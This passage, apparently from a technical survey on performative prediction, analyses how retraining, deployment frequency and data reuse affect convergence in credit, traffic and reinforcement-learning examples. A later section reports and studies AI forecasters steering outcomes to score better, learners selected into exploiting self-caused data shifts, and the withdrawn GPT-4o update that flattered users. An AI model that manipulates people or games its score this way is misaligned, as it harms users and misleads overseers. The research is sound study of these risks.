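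### The credit-scoring simulation

Perdomo and colleagues tested RRM on a simulated lender. They used records of 18,357 people from a public credit dataset, choosing them so that about 45 per cent had defaulted. Each record had ten features, and the simulated applicants could manipulate three: the share of their available credit they used, their number of open credit lines and their number of property loans. The lender predicted default with logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of features into a probability, plus a quadratic penalty on the weights.

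Applicants wanted a low predicted risk, but changing their features had a cost, so each applicant changed every manipulable feature by −ε times that feature's weight in the model. These changes did not affect their chance of repaying. The simulation therefore covers gaming by applicants but leaves out the effects of interest rates on default and on who applies.

RRM converged within a few rounds when ε was small but failed to converge when ε was large. In a version with only two features, both manipulable, the models settled close to the performative optimum for small ε and oscillated for large ε.

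Of the values of ε that the researchers tried, only the smallest, 0.01, satisfied the theorem's condition. The penalty made γ about 0.054, and β was at least 2, so the guarantee could not extend beyond ε ≈ 0.027. Even at that limit, a weight of 1 would make applicants change a feature by less than 3 per cent of its standard deviation.

RRM itself can converge far beyond the limit of the original guarantee. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2022) adapted the same simulation in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, and their version of RRM still converged at ε = 25, nearly a thousand times that limit. One likely reason is that the theorem allows for the worst possible shift in any direction, whereas these applicants could change only three features and did so in a regular way.

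A factor above one is weak evidence that retraining will fail. The simulation also provides only weak evidence that retraining would work at a real bank, because the researchers chose how applicants react. A real lender would have to estimate ε from past deployments, and a lender that has deployed only twice has very little data for this.

### Neural networks

The loss of a neural network is generally not convex in its parameters, so the original theorem does not apply to most modern models. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel, 2023) avoids this problem by measuring the distance between models' predictions instead of their parameters. People usually react to a model's predictions, and two networks with very different parameters can make identical ones. Common losses such as squared error are also strongly convex in the prediction, even when they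 are not in the parameters.

Their version of sensitivity requires

χ²(D(f′), D(f)) ≤ ε · ‖f − f′‖²

where f and f′ are the prediction functions of two models. The χ² divergence compares how probable each record is under the two distributions. Each round then shrinks the distance between predictions by the factor √(Cε) · M/γ. M is the largest possible gradient of the loss with respect to the prediction, and C limits how much rarer any kind of record can become after a deployment.

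The χ² divergence places a stricter condition on the data than the earth mover's distance does. It is infinite if one model produces records that are impossible under the other, so the condition excludes cases where all applicants shift a feature to a new value. Mofakhami and colleagues show that they cannot simply use the earth mover's distance instead. They construct a case that meets all their other conditions but in which RRM alternates between two models for any value of ε.

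The factor above also assumes that the average of any two permitted prediction functions is permitted, which is not true of a network of fixed size. For real networks trained with the squared error, the proven factor is twice as large, and the predictions converge only to a neighbourhood of a stable point. This neighbourhood shrinks as the network gets better at approximating the ideal predictions.

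The experiment used the same credit dataset and a small two-layer network. The lender rejects an applicant with probability f(x) + δ, where f(x) is the predicted risk and δ is a constant. A rejected applicant returns with manipulable features redrawn from the original population. The guaranteed factor for a real network is 2(1 − δ)/δ, which is below one when δ exceeds 0.67. At δ = 0.9 the factor is 0.22, and four rounds are enough for a hundredfold reduction, down to the limit set by the network's approximation error. At δ = 0.7 it is 0.86, and the same reduction takes 30 rounds. RRM converged experimentally at both values. The theoretical guarantee does not cover the other two values tested, 0.1 and 0.4.

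However, when δ is high, the lender's model has little effect on who is rejected. At δ = 0.9, every applicant has at least a 90 per cent chance of rejection, and the model's prediction can add at most 10 percentage points. The result extends the theorem to neural networks, but in this example it still covers only cases where the model's influence is weak.

### People who react slowly

Brown and colleagues let the data depend on their own past as well as on the current model. If d is the current distribution and the organisation deploys θ, the next distribution is

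d′ = Tr(d; θ)

where Tr is a fixed rule, the *transition map*. For instance, a quarter of borrowers might adapt to the new model in each round while the rest carry on as before. In this setting ε limits how strongly the next distribution depends on either the model or the previous distribution. RRM converges if

ε(1 + β/γ) < 1

compared with εβ/γ < 1 in the original theorem. When β equals γ, the permitted sensitivity falls from 1 to ½.

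Brown and colleagues show with a small example that this stricter condition is necessary. The loss is the squared error, and each new outcome equals 1 + εd + εθ, where d is the previous outcome. RRM sets θ equal to the previous outcome, so the two effects add up and each round multiplies the distance between successive models by 2ε. If ε is 0.4, shrinking this distance a hundredfold takes 21 rounds. It would take six if people reacted only to the current model, with outcomes of 1 + εθ.

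The stable point can also be further from the optimum, the model with the lowest loss once the population has fully adapted to it. The bound on this distance becomes 2L_zε/(γ(1 − ε)), which is twice the original bound when ε = ½.

In their version of the credit simulation, Brown and colleagues divided the population into three equal groups. One reacted to the current model, one to the previous model and one to the model before that. At ε = 1 and ε = 25, accuracy reached a high level long before the models stopped changing. An organisation that will deploy only a few times may therefore get most of the accuracy without reaching the stable point.

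The early rounds were less fair, however. At ε = 25, the fastest group received 2.37 per cent more favourable predictions than the slowest over the first ten rounds, because its members were already adapting to the latest model. The difference later disappeared, but an organisation that stopped after three rounds would not reach that point.

### Data that also change for other reasons

Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, consider data that shift only partly because of the model. In round t the distribution is

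Dₜ(θ) = (1 − αₜ)D(θ) + αₜPₜ

Pₜ describes the part of the data that the model does not affect, and αₜ is that part's share of the total. Pₜ may stay the same or change from round to round, for instance because of a recession or a new law.

The data that do not depend on the model help retraining settle, because they reduce the factor to (1 − αₜ)εβ/γ. If they make up half of the data, a factor of 0.9 falls to 0.45, and a hundredfold reduction takes six rounds instead of 44. A factor of 1.2, which could make RRM diverge, falls to 0.6.

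But if Pₜ changes, the stable point moves. RRM approaches the stable point of the round its data came from, but the stable point may have moved by the time the organisation deploys the new model. Lee and Zrnic therefore compare the model's performative risk in each round with that of the current stable point. Their bound on the total difference grows with the distance that the stable point travels.

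In a simulation of a lender fitted to credit-card records, applicants manipulated some of their features. Repeated risk minimisation (RRM) did better when a larger share of the data was unaffected by the model, as long as that share stayed fixed between rounds. When the unaffected data changed at random every round, a large share made RRM do worse. A bank therefore cannot assume that retraining will work well just because its model has little influence on the data.

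If the stable point moves by one unit per round and the factor is 0.5, the bound on the model's distance from its target levels off at two units, no matter how many more rounds there are. How far the stable point moves in a round also depends on how long the round lasts. The economy has far more time to change between models at a lender that retrains every eighteen months than at a platform that retrains every night, so the lender may fall further behind even if its borrowers hardly react to the model.

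## What is gained and lost by deploying less often?

A company that deploys less often can make more changes to its model before people react. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call the changes that stay inside the company "private updates" and the changes it deploys "public updates". Methods for reaching a stable point differ in how many private updates they make for each public one.

### From one step to complete training

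*Repeated gradient descent* makes only one update per deployment. The company learns the whole distribution D(θₖ), takes one step in the direction that lowers the loss on it, and deploys the result:

θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − η · ∇Risk(θₖ, D(θₖ))

Here η is the step size, and the gradient treats the distribution as fixed. Greedy deploy takes the same kind of step, but estimates the gradient from a single record. Lazy deploy collects n(k) records under the k-th model, takes one step per record without deploying, and then deploys the result. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues let n(k) grow as n₀k^α. As the batches grow, each deployed model comes closer to the one RRM would have deployed.

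| Method | Data between deployments | Training between deployments |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy deploy | one record | one step |
| Repeated gradient descent | the whole distribution | one step |
| Lazy deploy | a growing batch | one step per record |
| RRM | the whole distribution | to the minimum |

Repeated gradient descent saves computing time, but, as Kehrenberg and colleagues point out, it does not reduce the number of times the company has to deploy and observe the result. It often needs more deployments than RRM. In the coin example, if each gradient step covers half the distance to the model that full training would return, 24 per cent of the distance to the stable point remains after three deployments, compared with 1.6 per cent under RRM.

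Full training can need more deployments than partial training when people react against the prediction. Suppose that rain adds six minutes to a trip, but each minute of forecast delay keeps enough drivers at home to cut the actual delay by half a minute. A forecast of four minutes is stable because it leads to a four-minute delay. If a traffic service starts by forecasting no delay, full training gives forecasts of 6, 3 and then 4.5 minutes. Moving only halfway to the fully trained forecast each time gives 3, 3.75 and 3.94. Full training overshoots because it fits the traffic that the old forecast produced, and the new forecast then changes that traffic.

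However, small steps do not always work. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that repeated gradient descent can fail for every choice of step sizes once ε reaches γ/β, the same limit as in the theorem for RRM.

### Records against deployments

Below that limit, greedy deploy converges even though it sees only one record at a time. *Stochastic optimization with decision-dependent distributions* (Drusvyatskiy and Xiao, 2020) explains why. If the company could train on the data that the stable model would produce, the gradient would pull its model towards the stable point with a strength of at least γ per unit of distance. But the company trains on data from its current model, which changes the gradient by at most εβ per unit of distance. A pull of at least γ − εβ per unit of distance remains, and this change in the gradient disappears as the model approaches the stable point.

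The bound of Mendler-Dünner and colleagues for greedy deploy contains the same quantity. After k deployments, the expected squared distance to the stable point is at most

M / ((γ − εβ)²k + 8L²)

where M and L are constants that depend on the noise in the gradients and, for M, also on the starting distance. To bring the squared distance down to δ, greedy deploy therefore needs on the order of 1/δ records and the same number of deployments. Lazy deploy needs on the order of 1/δ^(1/α) deployments and, if the first batches are large enough, roughly 1/δ^((α+1)/α) records. The survey by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner prints the number of deployments as 1/δ^α, which would mean that faster-growing batches require more deployments. The original proof supports 1/α.

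For a distance of 0.01, δ is 0.0001. With all constants set to one, the formulas give:

| Method | Deployments | Records |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy deploy | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Lazy deploy, α = 1 | 10,000 | 100,000,000 |
| Lazy deploy, α = 2 | 100 | 1,000,000 |
| Lazy deploy, α = 4 | 10 | 100,000 |

Lazy deploy uses more records than greedy deploy in every row, but a higher α lowers the figures in both columns. The last batch needs about 10,000 records whatever α is, because the final model's accuracy depends mainly on that batch. With a low α, batches reach this size only after many deployments, and the method discards the records from all the earlier ones.

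The table cannot be extended to two or three deployments by raising α further, because the full bound for lazy deploy has another term, which shrinks only as fast as RRM itself converges. If the factor εβ/γ is 0.9, ten deployments can leave 35 per cent of the original distance, however many records the company collects in between, because more data only make each round more exact.

The extra records are less necessary. Drusvyatskiy and Xiao show how to modify several standard algorithms so that they require about as many records as before but only logarithmically many deployments. Suppose, for example, that each round halves the distance to the stable point and that each batch is four times as large as the previous one, so that the sampling error also halves. All the earlier batches together then contain only about a third as many records as the last, and reducing the distance a hundredfold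 takes seven rounds.

These results assume that the data change gradually with the model. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* avoids this assumption by using random mixtures of models, but the number of deployments required grows as a power of the desired accuracy. A newer method by Farina and Perdomo needs exponentially fewer. It treats the search as an *expected variational inequality*, where the goal is to find a distribution over models such that moving towards any single alternative would not help on average.

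Kehrenberg and colleagues doubt that RRM is practical when every record has to come from a real deployment. They consider it feasible only where records are easy to generate, as in a simulation, because it can take many rounds with many records in each. This is a fair objection to using RRM to reach the stable point. It is weaker against the claim that organisations use RRM for a few rounds, since a bank that retrains to keep its model current may not be trying to reach a stable point.

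### Weak and strong reactions

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues compared greedy deploy and lazy deploy on estimating an average that depends on the published estimate. If the company publishes θ, the records have an average of 10 + εθ and a standard deviation of 0.1. Both methods started at θ = 10. Lazy deploy used n(k) = k, so it collected one record before its first new deployment, two before the second, and so on. Greedy deploy did better when ε was small and lazy deploy when it was large.

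The task is simple enough to work out the typical errors from the published step sizes. After 50,000 records they are approximately:

| Method | Deployments | Error at ε = 0.2 | Error at ε = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | – | 2.5 | 90 |
| Greedy deploy | 50,000 | 0.0008 | 1.4 |
| Lazy deploy | 315 | 0.006 | 0.013 |

When the reaction is weak, data from earlier deployments remain nearly valid. Greedy deploy in effect averages over all 50,000 records, while the final model under lazy deploy depends mostly on the last batch of about 315. When the reaction is strong, the net pull γ − εβ is only a tenth of γ, and greedy deploy is still far from the stable point when the run ends. Lazy deploy gets there much earlier, and its only remaining error is sampling noise.

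They found the same pattern in the simulated lender of Perdomo and colleagues, where applicants adjust their features to get a better score. The theory guarantees convergence in this simulator for ε up to about 0.011. Greedy deploy did better at ε = 0.001, and lazy deploy did much better at ε = 100, especially with a higher α. But an ε of 100 is about 9,000 times the guaranteed limit, and the researchers had to use different step sizes from those their theorem prescribes for greedy deploy. The result is therefore evidence about this simulator more than a test of the theory.

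An organisation that can deploy only a few times has little practical choice between the two methods. A lender cannot deploy after every loan, so it cannot use greedy deploy even where reactions are weak. By waiting, it loses the use of its older records if it trains only on the latest batch.

### Training on data from earlier deployments

Keeping the older records is one way to save rounds. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, by Khorsandi and colleagues, studies methods that train on a weighted combination of the datasets from all deployments so far:

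Dₜ = Σ aᵢD(θᵢ), where the weights aᵢ add up to one

*Affine risk minimisers* train each new model on a weighted average of the datasets collected so far. Repeated risk minimisation (RRM) is the special case that puts all the weight on the latest dataset. The whole class has the same stable points, because once the model stops changing, every new dataset comes from the same distribution, and averaging the datasets leaves that distribution unchanged.

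RRM's guaranteed factor of εβ/γ per round cannot be improved, but Khorsandi and colleagues show that averaging the two latest datasets can succeed where RRM fails. This result uses the framework for neural networks, which measures distances between predictions. If r is the factor by which RRM is guaranteed to shrink these distances in each round, then with the average of two datasets each change of model is at most

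(√3/2) · r

times the larger of the two previous changes. The method therefore converges for r up to about 1.155, where RRM requires r to be below one. The proof needs a somewhat stricter condition on how the data shift, which is close to the original one when deployment does not make any kind of record much rarer.

The gain in speed is smaller than √3/2 implies, because the bound refers to the larger of two earlier changes and so guarantees a reduction only every second round. For r = 0.9, a hundredfold reduction takes about 37 rounds instead of 44. Below r = 0.87, the guarantee is weaker than plain RRM's, although the method may still do better in practice.

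Whether including older data helps again depends on the direction of the reaction. In the traffic example, full training on the average of the last two datasets gives forecasts of 6, 4.5, 3.4 and 4.03 minutes. The fourth is much closer to the stable value of 4 than RRM's fourth forecast, 3.75, because the errors in the two datasets partly cancel. In the coin example, the models approach the stable point from one side, so older data only slow their approach. For instance, mixing in the original records gave 0.225 instead of 0.25.

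Other weights might do better than a simple average, but Khorsandi and colleagues prove that no affine risk minimiser can guarantee a factor below εβ/(2γ) per round in the framework of Perdomo and colleagues. If RRM's factor is 0.9, this limit is 0.45. A method that reached it would need six rounds instead of 44 for a hundredfold reduction, but no known method does.

They also tested the idea on the simulated lender of Mofakhami and colleagues, whose rejected applicants return with redrawn features. They measured how much a model's loss changed when people reacted to its deployment. Using two datasets instead of one nearly halved this change, particularly in the early rounds, and adding more datasets helped progressively less. Memory and training time grew in proportion to the number of datasets. The early improvement is encouraging for organisations that deploy rarely, but a model whose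 loss barely changes after deployment can still have a high loss.

### When the environment adjusts slowly

Old data are also useful when people need several periods to get used to a model. *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues, 2024) studies this case for a system that learns a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each situation. For example, users of an online platform may change their habits gradually after the platform changes its policy.

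Under *delayed repeated retraining*, which Brown and colleagues introduced for prediction, the platform keeps each policy for several periods and retrains only on data from the last one, when users have had the most time to adjust. Rank and colleagues prove that this can take fewer retrainings than updating the policy every period. It may still take more time overall because each policy stays in place for longer.

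Their own method, *Mixed Delayed Repeated Retraining*, also uses the data from the waiting periods. Each period contributes v times as many records as the one before, where v is a constant greater than 1. With three periods and v = 1.1, a training set of 1,000 records would contain about 302 from the first period, 332 from the second and 366 from the third. Delayed retraining would have to collect all 1,000 in the last period. The proven advantage over delayed retraining is therefore that the method needs fewer records per period, while the bound on the number of retrainings is the same. The saving is largest when the environment changes slowly, since the earlier records are then almost as informative as the latest ones.

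In the experiment, one simulated agent proposed moves on a grid and a second agent, which adapted gradually, overrode some of them. The mixed method settled fastest at both speeds of adaptation shown in the main comparison, even though it retrained a third as often as the method that updated every period. Settling was measured by how far the policies were from those the same run ended with after almost 12,000 deployments. The test shows how quickly the policies stopped changing over a very long run, but gives little indication of how good they would be after three retrainings.

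All these methods use data from one deployment to improve a later one, so they do not help an organisation that deploys only once. In the coin example, full training on the original distribution returns θ = 0.2 under RRM, lazy deploy and affine risk minimisation alike. The methods also do not weaken people's reaction to a given model. They only reach the stable point sooner, which does not help if that point is bad. In the variant of the coin example where the stable model has the highest performative risk of all, a faster method would bring the bank to that model in fewer rounds.

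## Does this regime lead models to steer people?

The training loss under RRM does not reward steering (lowering the loss by changing the data). The bank compares candidate models on existing records, so a candidate that would make future borrowers more predictable gains no advantage during training.

This argument covers a single training run. An organisation also decides which of its finished models to deploy, and that decision can depend on how people react to them.

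### Forecasts that affect what they predict

*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) studies a forecaster, human or AI, whose published forecast changes the probability of the event. A *proper scoring rule* gives the best expected score for reporting one's true beliefs, provided the report cannot influence the outcome. Negative squared error is one example.

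Let p be the published probabilities, f(p) the probabilities that hold once p is public, and S(p, q) the expected score of forecast p when outcomes follow the probabilities q. A forecaster who maximises S(p, f(p)) can improve the score by being accurate or by making the event easier to predict, and will often trade some accuracy for predictability. Oesterheld and colleagues count a forecast as honest if it is self-consistent, meaning that p = f(p), so the forecast is still correct after publication.

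They prove that for every strictly proper scoring rule, there are situations where only one forecast is self-consistent and another forecast scores higher. If f varies smoothly and at random, the best-scoring forecast is almost never self-consistent unless it gives some outcome a probability of zero.

They also simulated events with five possible outcomes and a randomly chosen linear f, using a quadratic score. In the 948 simulations that finished, the best-scoring forecast was on average 0.100 away from the probabilities it brought about, and in a quarter of them this error exceeded 0.138. The best-scoring forecast was on average 0.152 away from the self-consistent one. These are straight-line distances across all five probabilities. For a yes-or-no event, a distance of 0.1 means the forecast is off by about 7 percentage points. Real events do not react to forecasts according to random matrices,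 so the simulations show that the errors can be substantial, but not how large they would be in practice.

A different scoring rule helps only in simple cases. With two outcomes and a known limit on the forecaster's influence, some rules make the error as small as desired. But under these rules the penalty for the same mistake varies enormously with the true probability, for example between one half and two thirds, so a model may learn poorly where the penalty is small. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

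RRM avoids the problem by holding the outcome probabilities fixed while it chooses the forecast:

pₜ₊₁ = arg max over p of S(p, f(pₜ)) = f(pₜ)

Each forecast equals the probabilities that the previous one produced, so the process can settle only on a self-consistent forecast. Training by small steps has the same property if it uses a *stop-gradient*, an instruction to treat f(p) as a constant when computing the gradient. For the quadratic score, the step then follows 2(f(p) − p), which is zero only when the forecast is self-consistent. Ordinary training on observed outcomes does this automatically, because the outcomes have already happened when it computes the gradient.

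Some forms of reinforcement learning instead try various forecasts and reinforce those that scored well. A system trained this way learns to maximise S(p, f(p)), which includes the forecast's influence on the outcome. The protection against steering therefore comes from how the training algorithm computes its updates, so a company that trains this way lacks it even if it deploys rarely.

### Honest but harmful forecasts

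Self-consistency does not make a forecast harmless. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper's AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the prediction to decide whether to withdraw their money. If the published probability is p, the true probability becomes

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

The forecasts 10, 60 and 90 per cent are all self-consistent. Under RRM, a first forecast of 50 per cent leads to forecasts of 47.6, 44.6 and 41.0 per cent, and eventually to 10 per cent. A first forecast of 70 per cent leads to 71.8, 73.8 and 75.9 per cent, and eventually to 90 per cent. The first forecast therefore determines whether the bank will probably survive, and the training loss does not depend on which result is better.

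Maximising the score would be worse here, because the forecast with the highest quadratic score is that a run is certain, which raises the true probability to 94.6 per cent. Oesterheld and colleagues see it as an advantage of RRM that its result depends on accidents such as the starting point rather than on a goal the system pursues. They suggest using such forecasters only where there is a single self-consistent forecast and it is desirable. The newspaper could not easily check these conditions, because it would have to know how readers would react to forecasts it has never published.

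### Making forecasters compete

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) gives the example of an intensive-care unit that provides extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death exceeds 70 per cent. Some patients have a 90 per cent risk without this care and a 20 per cent risk with it. Retraining would alternate between high and low predictions for them, because each prediction brings about the opposite result. The most accurate single prediction is exactly 70 per cent, which leaves these patients without the care that would save most of them. The paper proposes asking instead for a separate forecast for each available action, so that the recipient can choose the best outcome.

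Asking for forecasts of the outcome both with and without extra care removes this problem but creates another. The hospital observes the outcome only for the option it picks. A 90 per cent death rate is easier to predict than a 20 per cent one, so a forecaster can get a better score by falsely claiming that extra care is useless. The hospital then withholds the care and never discovers the error.

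Hudson proposes using at least two forecasters and subtracting the average score of the others from each one's score. Making the outcome more predictable raises all their scores equally, so the gain cancels out. The hospital judges each option by the most favourable forecast it receives. If one forecaster is too pessimistic about extra care, another can score higher by giving the true figure. If one is too optimistic, the hospital tries the option and a more accurate rival scores higher. Hudson proves that, under certain symmetry conditions, only competitive scoring of this kind makes honest forecasting optimal while letting the hospital always take its preferred action.

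Hudson tested the idea on simulated decisions with eight actions and eight outcomes, and deliberately let the training gradient pass through the forecast's influence on the decision. Without competition, the models became more accurate about the action the decision-maker chose but less accurate about the actions overall, and the decisions soon stopped improving. Competition prevented this and also reduced manipulation a model had already learned.

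The proofs assume that all forecasters know the true probabilities, which a hospital's models would not. The method also needs somebody who can choose between the actions, as a hospital can, but in the bank run thousands of depositors each decide for themselves. For an organisation that already uses RRM, competition adds little protection within a training run. In Hudson's experiment, competing against an identical copy produced nearly the same gradients as training with the influence on decisions removed. Competition matters more when a model searches for forecasts that score highly, or when something other than the gradient selects between models.

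### Selection can reward what training ignores

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) asked whether an otherwise harmless learning algorithm starts to exploit changes it causes in the data when an *outer loop* selects among several learners. They call such a change *auto-induced distributional shift*, and they call an incentive to cause it *hidden* if the algorithm behaves as though the incentive did not exist.

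The outer loop was population-based training, which trains many learners side by side. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best fifth. It also randomly varies settings such as the learning rate.

In one test, a learner predicts two random numbers that each average zero, so the best prediction for both is zero. But predicting more than 0.5 for one number makes the other exactly zero in the next step. If the other number normally has a variance of 1, the learner can add about 0.25 to its loss now to reduce its loss by 1 in the next step. Learners didn't do this under ordinary gradient training, because the later reduction is not part of the current loss. They often did under population-based training, because those that happened to predict more than 0.5 had lower losses and the outer loop copied them.

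Another test used a game in which cooperating lowers the current reward by half a point and raises the next by one point. The researchers set the learners to consider only the immediate reward, so the intended behaviour was never to cooperate. Again, learners given ordinary training behaved as intended, but large populations with frequent selection often learned to cooperate. This happened even when selection followed every step. Krueger and colleagues suggest that a learner that cooperated on one step had probably cooperated on the previous step too, so cooperation and high rewards occurred together.

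The same correlation can lead to unintended behaviour without an outer loop. Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action from past rewards, mostly cooperated in 10 of 30 runs. It did this only with a particular starting memory, and always behaved as intended without it.

Their remedy, *context swapping*, moves the learners between parallel copies of the environment. If a learner makes its environment more predictable, the next learner placed there gets the benefit, so selection no longer favours the one that made the change. In both tests, context swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour almost to the level of ordinary training. The main exception was a population of ten with selection after every step, where learners still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time.

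In a simulation of news recommendation, context swapping did not noticeably reduce the recommenders' effects on users' interests or on which users visited. Twenty recommenders learned to predict which article a user would click on. Users became more interested in the topics they were shown, and user types with little interest in the top article visited less often. Selecting recommenders for accuracy made them accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests faster and further. The audience usually ended up as a single type of user. Krueger and colleagues explain that the audiences in different copies of the simulation become less alike, so when a recommender moves to another copy, its predictions no longer fit the users there.

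The simulation's rules made users change under every recommender, so it does not show that selection is necessary for people to change. Among recommenders with an accuracy below 60 per cent, those under selection caused less change than the others. Selection increased the change only among more accurate recommenders.

### Live tests as an outer loop

Many companies use a *live test*, also called an A/B test, to choose between finished models. They give each version to a different random group of users, compare the results and deploy the version that does best. Training each version is the inner loop, and choosing between them is the outer loop. Even if each version was trained on fixed data, the live test measures it on data its users produced after reacting to it. Choosing the version with the lowest loss therefore selects for low performative risk. Oesterheld and colleagues likewise warn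 that a search over training settings can get around a stop-gradient if it judges each setting by the resulting model's score in use.

In the coin example, a bank that looked only at existing records would choose the stable model over θ = 0.4. If it instead ran a live test until both groups had reacted, it would choose θ = 0.4, which has the lower loss after deployment. The bank would then have chosen a model because of how it changed the data, although no training run rewarded that.

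A live test can reward only changes that happen during the test and mainly affect the group using that version. A two-week test on a video platform can favour a version that changes viewing habits in that time, but a lender would have to wait a year or more for defaults. Drivers using two versions of a traffic service share the same roads, so if one version makes traffic easier to predict, the other benefits too.

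A company that deploys only a few times may also select between models only a few times. In Krueger and colleagues' simple tests, the problem was worst with many learners and frequent selection, so a lender that compares two models every eighteen months faces less risk than a platform that tests hundreds of changes a year. But a company can test many versions before each deployment, so the number of deployments can understate how much selection takes place.

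In *Incentive Alignment in Online Experimentation*, Soumalias, Mudd and Zaidi (2026), writing from inside such a company, Meta, describe platforms where the developers of new features also decide what to test and typically receive rewards based on the average effects they measure. They worry that luck inflates these measurements. They propose sample splitting, which uses separate data to choose a change and to judge it, and shrinkage, which discounts the measured effects. Neither remedy is designed to prevent steering. If a version gets more clicks because it has changed users' habits, the effect is real and will also appear in a second group of users.

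### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, partly on the basis of a live test. According to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI had added to its reinforcement learning a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting such behaviour.

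Before release, OpenAI's standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users in the live test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. It released the update because of positive signals from users, completed the rollout on 25 April and began to withdraw the update three days later. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

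The case shows that a company can let a live test decide a release against the judgement of people who examined the model, and that what the test measures can differ from what is good for users. It doesn't show that the model gained approval by changing its users. People may have rated agreeable answers higher from the start, in which case the company had learned an existing preference. To detect steering, the company would have had to measure whether users' preferences or behaviour changed during the test and whether those changes improved the ratings.

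It is also weak evidence about RRM, because the update came from reinforcement learning on several reward signals, and the live test compared approval and usage rather than prediction error. The clearest parallel with RRM is that OpenAI was choosing between finished versions. OpenAI has since committed to blocking releases over concerns about a model's behaviour even when live tests look good, which limits the influence of such tests on what it releases.

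### What should mitigation protect?

A bank that wants to reduce the side effects of retraining must first decide whether to aim for a stable model, low loss on the data that its model brings about, or low loss on the original distribution. The coin example has a different winner for each aim.

| Model | Loss on original data | Loss on induced data | What retraining would still gain |
|---|---|---|---|
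| RRM, round 1 (θ = 0.2) | 0.210 | 0.190 | 0.0025 |
| Stable point (θ = 0.267) | 0.214 | 0.179 | 0 |
| Performative optimum (θ = 0.4) | 0.250 | 0.170 | 0.0100 |

The performative optimum has the lowest loss in use, but on the original data it does no better than predicting one half for everybody. These columns don't measure how much the bank changes people's lives. Even the first-round model, which does best on the original data, raises the rate of the outcome in one group from 70 to 75 per cent.

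Cyffers and colleagues test their final models on the original distribution, which also affects how much regularisation looks best. Half of the features in their setting are spurious, meaning that they have no effect of their own on the outcome. They can still be correlated with features that do, and the model's influence can also make them correlated with the outcome. Testing on the original data shows whether a model has come to rely on these features. This is useful if the bank regards its own influence as contamination, or wants to use the model on people who have not yet reacted to it. It is less informative about how well the model will predict the behaviour of the bank's current customers.

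Minimising performative risk can have larger side effects than ignoring the influence. Tsoy, Kirev and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables*, compare it with a naive method that forecasts the rate it last observed. Suppose that an outcome occurs in 70 per cent of cases without a model, and that the forecast has a weight of one quarter in determining the new rate. Their formulas then give the following results for one deployment:

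| How people react | Method | Forecast | Resulting rate | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the forecast | Naive | 70% | 70% | 0.210 |
| Towards the forecast | Minimise performative risk | 80% | 72.5% | 0.205 |
| Against the forecast | Naive | 70% | 60% | 0.250 |
| Against the forecast | Minimise performative risk | 60% | 62.5% | 0.235 |

When people's reactions move the outcome towards the forecast, the naive method is accurate and changes nothing. Minimising performative risk exaggerates the forecast because this makes the outcome more predictable. Tsoy and colleagues give the example of a drug with a placebo effect. An exaggerated forecast would make the drug work slightly better, but would also make it harder for patients to compare drugs.

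When people react against the forecast, the naive method moves the rate further and has the larger error. But with repeated retraining, it eventually forecasts the correct rate of 62 per cent in this example, while the other method still forecasts 60 per cent when the true rate is 62.5. Minimising performative risk over the long run can make the forecast swing between extremes if people react strongly and the company updates its forecasts before they can adapt.

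The result that naive forecasting changes nothing depends on how Tsoy and colleagues model the reaction. They assume the new rate is an average of the forecast and the rate without a model, so forecasting the rate without a model leaves it unchanged. In the coin example, the forecast's effect instead adds to the original association, and plain RRM raises the rate from 70 to 77 per cent. Minimising performative risk still raises it more, to 80 per cent.

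A model that changes its own training data can also make it harder to learn about people it has not yet reached. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) describes a job centre that retrains a model on its own clients before an agency applies it to the whole country. The model predicts who will remain unemployed, and the centre offers training to those at high risk. The more clients the centre helps, the less its records resemble those of job seekers elsewhere. Rodemann and colleagues prove an upper limit on how much worse the retrained model can perform on the original population than the best available model. The limit rises with the share of clients whose records change and with the number of retraining rounds. The rise with retraining rounds is exponential if the data react strongly enough to the model.

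German records of 60,147 people who lost their jobs in 2012 illustrate a related limit. Within 14 days, the records of 1,816 people (3 per cent) had changed. If all these changes were reactions to a model, we could be 95 per cent confident that its average loss on the wider population would exceed its training loss by at most 0.3. Of this, 0.29 comes from the changed records and 0.01 from the limited sample size. A gap of 0.3 is large, since predicting a probability of one half for everyone gives a loss of 0.69 on the same scale. No actual model caused these changes, so the calculation shows how the limit behaves but doesn't estimate how much accuracy a job centre would lose.

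Rodemann and colleagues conclude that the initial model has the best guarantee when an organisation trains on its own sample and deploys to a population that will also react. They recommend using the later, changed records to estimate how many people will respond. A later model can still be better despite its weaker guarantee, because the guarantees allow for the worst case, in which the people in the sample fulfil the predictions and everyone else does the opposite. In the coin example, where everyone reacts in the same way, a second round of retraining reduces the avoidable loss after deployment from 0.0025 to 0.0002.

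## Why do methods that account for the model's influence need many deployments?

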